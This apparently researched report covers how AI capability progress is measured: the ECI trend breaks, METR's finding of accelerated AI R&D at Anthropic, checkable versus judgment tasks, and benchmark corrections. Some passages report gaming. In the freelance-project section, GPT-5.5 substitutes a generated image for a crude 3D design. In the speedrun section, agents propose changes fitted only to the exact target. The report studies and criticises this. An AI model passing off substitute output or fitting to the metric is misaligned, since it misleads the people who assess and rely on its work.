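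That distance is 0.84 in the original paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 points. A ten-point gain is about 0.42 units. It would raise a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 84% on one with a slope of 4.

The straightness of the ECI line is also partly a product of the scale. We could define a model's "strength" as exp(ability) and a benchmark's "hardness" as exp(difficulty), and write the same formula like this:

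odds of success = (strength / hardness)^slope

The predicted scores are the same whether a model's capability is expressed as ability or as strength, which is the exponential of ability. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is equivalent to their strength growing exponentially, by 73% a year. We can't determine from the benchmark scores which description of progress is better, or whether a ten-point gain in 2026 is as big an advance as a ten-point gain in 2023.

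A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. If ability starts rising twice as fast on a certain day, so does strength. But frontier models come out weeks or months apart and their scores are noisy, so it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one, which could disappear on a different scale.

### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the ability scores of frontier models. The best fit put the bend in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 after, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. The ratio of the two rates is 1.95, just short of the threshold, because they had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the ratio exceeded 2.

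Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, given moderate noise. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time in the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to December 2025 and again found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

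A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers, the date of the bend and the second slope. A fair test has to account for them. One common method, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for each extra number. With 20 models, a bent line has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 26% to get a better BIC score than a straight one.

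The other method is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* For the ECI, it compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off the predictions were over the following six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this to the end of the record. Epoch AI also dropped models one at a time to see whether a different curve would perform best.

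It applied this test to four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Faster progress with reasoning models |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Faster progress with reasoning models |
| Mathematics index | Questions from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath | Faster progress with reasoning models |
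| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts, without outside tools | One straight line |

Reasoning models are models trained like OpenAI's o1, whose first versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. On the first three metrics, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each metric, so the data aren't enough to determine whether progress sped up once or has kept speeding up.

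The three metrics that sped up are only partly independent evidence. FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three metrics lean towards mathematics and programming. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct results. Developers have also worked hard on both fields.

WeirdML V2 is the exception, and Epoch AI suggests that its tight limits differ from the conditions under which developers have recently trained their models. If so, the acceleration depends on the kind of work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up everywhere, but only weak evidence that it didn't speed up for programming under such limits.

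### Six points a year and fourteen

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data from 1 September 2026. It used only models that set a new record within their group when they came out, ten without reasoning and thirteen with it. The first group improved by 6 points a year and the second by 14. These are some of the records, with the two reference models:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
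| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | Aug 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
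| GPT-5.5 Pro (reasoning) | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two lines are also about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when reasoning models first appeared. At the old rate, that jump would have taken more than nine months. A single bent line can't include a jump, so the jump makes its slope steeper instead. This is one reason its rates of 8 and 15 differ from the two lines' rates of 6 and 14. The analyses also cover different periods and use slightly different editions of the scores.

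Reasoning can't have been the only cause of the acceleration, because the break that Ho and colleagues found came five months before the first reasoning model. In Epoch AI's table, the best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and then by 11 points in the next twelve months, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines an almost flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the first year may have been less flat than it looks. Even so, progress among models without reasoning seems to have sped up too.

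Since September 2024, one straight line has described the public frontier fairly well. GPT-5 Pro was about two points below it in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. No model released in the next nine weeks beat Fable 5, and by mid-August the line was two points above the best score. If the trend continues, the line reaches 167.7 on 5 November 2026, and the 90% interval for a new record model on that date is 164.2 to 173.7.

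### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores don't show what companies are doing with models they haven't released. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staff and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

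The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines the company's internal tests with outside benchmarks. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

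The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the statistical uncertainty in one method of calculation. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

The estimate also depends on a few recent models, because points at the end of a short line strongly influence its slope. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

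Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored much higher than the company's earlier models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that if the same chart included only public models, the whole change could also be described as a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out, but a combination of a jump and a faster pace remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for extending the line because a jump may come from one unusually large or well-made model and need not happen again.

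### A check against the public index

Epoch AI's table allows a rough outside check because it includes Anthropic's released models. Their scores rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. They then rose to 161.6 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, or 18 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. The ratio is 1.7 if the second period ends instead with Claude Fable 5, which came out six weeks earlier and scored slightly higher. The public figures therefore also point to an acceleration at Anthropic, though probably a smaller one than METR's.

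Anthropic's scores rose faster than the frontier partly because the company was catching up. Its Sonnet 4.5 scored more than three points below OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in the autumn of 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the highest score. This catching up may also be why METR's estimate falls when the calculation includes other companies' models.

The two indexes also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more programming tasks and more tasks that a model works through on its own over many steps, and that progress in mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's index. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference, and outsiders can't check it because some of Anthropic's tests are private. If the guess is right, both indexes could be accurate and still show different rates of progress. Todd thinks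 Anthropic's index is the better one to watch because programming skills matter more for speeding up AI research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this number very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not its share of the work. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. On this simple reckoning, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, and AI is responsible for a little under two-fifths of current progress.

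Most of AI's help comes from researchers using it as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary, though METR saw signs that these will soon grow. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual output can grow much faster than the company's rate of progress. If AI speeds up the steps that take half of a project's time twelvefold, but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

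The main competing explanation is that Anthropic put more resources into its research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing, but it was already growing before progress sped up, so only faster growth could help explain the change.

That argument also applies to other inputs, including staff, data and the computing power used for experiments. METR had figures for the number of employees and for computing power in many areas, and it presumably took them into account in reaching 80%. Without published figures, outsiders can't check that step or test whether a fast-growing company got faster results by hiring more people and running more experiments. The exclusion of training compute is the firmest part of METR's explanation, and the split between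 AI and everything else is much less secure.

If METR is right about training compute, research must have sped up by more than the index did. Ho and colleagues estimated that, with training compute held constant, better methods would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year, out of the total of 0.55. If growing compute kept supplying the other 0.25, a 1.9-fold increase in the total would require methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. This figure is rough, because their estimate for methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would put the required speed-up between two and six times, and because they derived it from public models across the industry.

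### Redactions, the reference period and checkable tasks

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that its findings depended on this evidence, but often could not describe it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he also acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them because details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Publishing it might therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other people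 try to interpret it.

The ratio also depends on the period METR compared the past year with. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better than it was. Epoch AI's public index somewhat reduces this concern, because it shows the frontier advancing faster after spring 2024 than before. METR's main reference period starts in March 2024, so if progress was slow in 2023, most of the slow period falls outside the comparison.

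The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic's rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it if overall capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has probably met it already. The index can't be used to tell whether it has, because 1.9 is just below 2 and the interval extends well to either side. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it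 plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while the AECI measures tasks with clear instructions that a program or another language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to such tasks, and that progress on work that is harder to define may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI has the same concern about its three accelerating metrics. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it would not show whether progress on harder-to-define work has sped up as much.

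## 2025–2026: tasks that no quick check can score

Most benchmark tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can score them within minutes by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a key. In a judgment task, only an informed person can assess the result, or nobody can tell until much later whether the work succeeded. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why so much office work consists of judgment tasks. Tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

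Researchers have to pay people to assess models' work on judgment tasks. This is slow and expensive, so the studies are small, and developers have often released better models by the time the results come out.

### The same code, scored twice

Open-source software projects receive most new code as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Maintainers, the people who run the project, review each one and either merge it into the official code or send it back. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 such tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. This is roughly what the model's one-hour time horizon would predict, since the tasks took people 1.3 hours on average.

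METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

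Four submissions is a small sample. If half of all passing submissions were good enough, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR's researchers, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects are stricter about documentation and style than most software teams.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose code maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets a score of 50%.

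On this scale, merge rates were 24 points lower than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge. Without the correction for the human fixes, the gap is 35 points. The correction is important because a stricter standard lowers people's scores too. The models' scores still fell more than people's, but the comparison favored people, who had usually revised their fixes after a first review. The models had one attempt and no feedback.

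The average human fix in the sample changed about 17 lines, so length doesn't explain these failures. Many of the rejections concerned style and project conventions, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent a good share of them. In other cases the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

The study doesn't settle whether the gap between merge rates and automatic scores is closing. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly, which would suggest the gap is widening. But when METR counted only models that held the record at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which suggests that developers were already working on it.

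### Developers with and without AI

AI-written code that needs another half-hour of work may still save a developer time, or it may take longer to fix than to write from scratch. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed AI on each task with 50% probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

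The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial shows a slowdown, but its size is uncertain. Earlier experiments had found that AI shortened programming tasks by between 21% and 56%, but those used artificial tasks that needed little background. The developers in this trial were unusual because they knew their own code extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add.

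METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. METR (2026) gave the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

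This can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI reduces her total from 56 hours to 20. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial because she dreads doing them by hand, the trial will show no saving. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't establish that, and METR's more detailed account calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. Even so, the 19% slowdown no longer describes how AI tools affect experienced developers. No later trial has replaced that figure, partly because many developers now run several AI agents at once and can't say how long any one task took.

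Other measures give larger numbers but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line written before 2025. The maintainer study gives reason to doubt this assumption, though the newest model it tested was several months older than those Anthropic was using.

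### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests models on 240 freelance projects outside software, including animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. The Decoder gives the projects' combined value as $144,000, or $600 each on average. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

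The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to Claude Fable 5, and the last three scores come from a newer leaderboard at Scale Labs.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
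| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The best models still fall short on nearly four projects in five, but the automation rate has risen more than eightfold in about a year. Because the scores started near zero, the odds of success measure the pace better than the percentages do. The odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.27, a factor of ten. Another tenfold rise would bring the automation rate to around 74%, so a score of 21% doesn't show that this work will stay out of reach.

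Some of the rise is due to a better harness. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety gave models a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would, which improved the results. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the others tested with it had $50.

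Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI until the judge's average pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human figure of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, but a chart of its results would greatly overstate progress.

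The judge failed because checking this work takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To notice the substitution, a reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and current AI models are poor at operating such programs.

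OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, also has professionals compare AI work with human work, but the results are very different. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and accounting, and mostly ask for documents, spreadsheets or slides. They take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Professionals in the same occupation compare the two versions without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and they rated its work at least as good as the human's in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

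These percentages include ties, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. Even so, the GDPval figures put models ahead of professionals on well-specified documents. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on RLI, although both tests count wins and ties against a professional's work. RLI's projects take people longer, but success on RLI doesn't fall as projects get longer, so the kind of product more likely explains the gap. Language models can write a memo or a spreadsheet directly as text or code, while an animation or a 3D model requires visual judgment and skill with specialised software.

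GDPval's tasks also come with complete instructions and the necessary files, whereas in a real job an accountant or lawyer often has to find out what the client needs. A score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of an occupation's work. OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

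### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in the summer of 2026, tests whether models also improve with practice. The models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly and can use what happened in earlier games. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "little evidence" of models learning from experience.

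The finding predates GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning. But EBR-bench tests improvement at a long and complicated game over many attempts, which is different from learning a small game within one session.

### The expenditure horizon

Research also depends on judgment, because researchers must choose what to try and decide what the evidence supports, but some research can be scored. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Since May 2024 they have reduced the time from 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. In July 2026, METR (2026) used this contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the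 money than people do on smaller budgets, but less on larger ones.

METR first had to estimate what an improvement costs when people make it. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours from the code of all the records. That estimate was lower, and METR raised it to match the contributors' memories. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which it rounded to $2,500.

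Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, with 32 GPUs and a budget of $10,000. They started from the record of March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured the training times. Both had only found lucky runs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

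Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. For that amount, it gained about 1.3%, the same as people would be expected to gain. By the end of its run, it had gained about 1.5%, or a little over a second. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

An agent that beats people at $1,000 won't necessarily beat them at $3,000, even if it gets three runs at $1,000 each. METR compares this to picking apples: an agent that can reach only the low branches picks those quickly, but sending it back doesn't help because the remaining apples are higher up. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. In the speedrun, the agents' progress levelled off, while people's cost per 1% had stayed surprisingly steady since January 2025.

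The dollar figures are much less certain than the speed-ups. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if 1% costs people $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000, a 120-fold range from a tenfold range in the assumption. METR's estimate of human costs also leaves out the GPUs that contributors used, while experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. A more economical harness would lower the agents' costs, but METR doubts it would lead to much larger speed-ups.

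Although the speedrun is scored by time, human judgment still mattered. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best agents' ideas, and he considered about 70% of them good enough to merge. He rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it got there. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from mergeable ideas.

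The starting record already included some improvements by AI, so the agents may have had fewer easy gains left to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The results therefore cover only models up to Opus 4.8, working without people. Researchers who use AI as an assistant might achieve much more than either could alone, but METR did not measure that.

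### Open problems with proofs that a program can check

Models have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, many of them still open. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728, a question about which products of factorials divide which others. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

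This removes most of the need for human judgment. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is what Erdős meant. For number 728, his wording allowed trivial answers, so mathematicians had to work out the intended version. Many problems on the list had also received little attention, so solving one does not necessarily mean succeeding where the best mathematicians had tried for years.

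Even so, hardly anyone could have solved it. The same model, GPT-5.2, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of RLI's freelance projects, which thousands of ordinary professionals could do competently.

### Difficulty, length or checkability

Three properties of a task might predict where models lag behind skilled people: how hard it is for people, how long it takes them, and whether a program can check the result. The tests above, plus one long programming test, allow a rough comparison.

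| Task | Difficulty for people | Length | Can a program score it? | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Very few could solve it | Open for decades | Yes | Solved, January 2026 |
| Rebuilding whole programs (MirrorCode) | Routine for experts | Up to tens of thousands of lines | Yes | 56%, June 2026 |
| Small software fixes (SWE-bench) | Routine for maintainers | About 17 lines | Only partly | Half of passing code not mergeable, models up to September 2025 |
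| Office documents (GDPval) | Routine for professionals | About 7 hours | No | 83% wins or ties, March 2026 |
| Freelance projects (RLI) | Routine for professionals | Median 11.5 hours | No | 21%, autumn 2026 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Hard even for experts | About 16 hours per 1% | Mostly | 1–1.5% faster, models up to Opus 4.8 |
| Improving at a board game (EBR-bench) | A hobby | Many games | Yes | Little learning, July 2026 |

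How hard a task is for people predicts model performance least well in this period. Models solved a problem that almost nobody could solve, but failed at most of the work that thousands of people do for a living.

Within software, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models, and METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. It doesn't hold across different kinds of work. RLI records how long each project took the professional, and models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as that time increases. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish some long ones in minutes. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, shows that models can complete some very long tasks when a computer can verify the result. Models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and the best scores 56%.

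Checkability is the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the two studies of pull requests. They compare the same code under two standards, so neither the task nor the model can explain the difference. Results from separate tests also support it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each pass 43% of the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, all of which have verifiable outcomes. That is about twice their rates on RLI, but the two benchmarks draw their tasks from different jobs, so something other than checkability could account for much of the gap.

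There are also clear exceptions in both directions. Models do very well on GDPval's documents, although no program can reliably score them. Models hardly improved at the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, even though it has definite rules and results, and agents soon stopped producing good ideas for the speedrun, even though it is timed.

These exceptions make more sense if how easily a task can be checked matters mainly during training. Reinforcement learning works best when each check is quick and takes little computation, but each attempt at the speedrun takes over a minute on eight expensive processors, and timings vary so much that confirming a small gain takes many repeats. Documents are hard to score with a program but easy for a language model to read, so an AI judge may be good enough to train on. None of these studies tests this explanation, and developers publish too little about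 their training for outsiders to test it.

If the explanation is right, the gap on judgment tasks should narrow as AI judges improve. METR raised this possibility in its 2025 comparison of tests and human review. The RLI judge was still far from good enough in 2026. A model trained with it would have been rewarded as much for a generated picture of a bathroom as for a 3D design.

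## January–September 2026: how published charts were revised

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. In January 2026, it revised the estimate to 320 minutes, mainly because it had changed its tasks. Each published version of a chart has its own tasks, scoring and statistical model, so a forecast based on one version can change when the next comes out, even if nobody has released a new AI model.

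In 2026, publishers added tasks, corrected faulty ones, changed their statistical models and reconsidered what counts as success. Some of these revisions affected forecasts more than others.

### New tasks in METR's suite

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, compared with 170 in the original. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the original suite, including these:

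| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

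The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the trend is stable. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the long-run line combines those models' time horizons from the old suite with newer models' horizons from the new one.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. They had passed its quality checks too late for the original suite, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, so a shift to the edge of the interval is larger than it looks.

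METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. When it ran the original tasks on the new software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes, while Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of these differences are random variation between runs, and METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the software.

The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times in version 1.1.

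### Faulty tasks in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Many of METR's 53 changes fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Well-known benchmarks have similar faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected edition of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of its problems.

Errors in an answer key lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Suppose the key is wrong for 20% of a test's problems. A model that can solve 10% of the problems scores about 8%, and one that can solve 95% scores about 76%. Correcting the key adds 2 points to the weak model's score and 19 to the strong model's, which makes progress look faster.

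The correction makes it harder to compare GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on the old Tier 4 problems with GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the corrected ones. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 unpublished problems. If Epoch AI had dropped only problems that the model failed, those 15 would be 35% of the corrected set of 43. Its score would rise further if the old key had marked some of its correct answers wrong. But for the correction to explain most of the rise to 98%, the old key would have to have marked about a dozen correct answers wrong, which seems unlikely.

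OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. In the Verified audit, it examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The error rate across the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where faults were most likely. Still, those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem could lose up to 16 percentage points.

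The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. In METR's study of pull requests, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench's tests. The tests are therefore too strict in some places and too lenient in others, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the old scores.

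### The correction of 3 March

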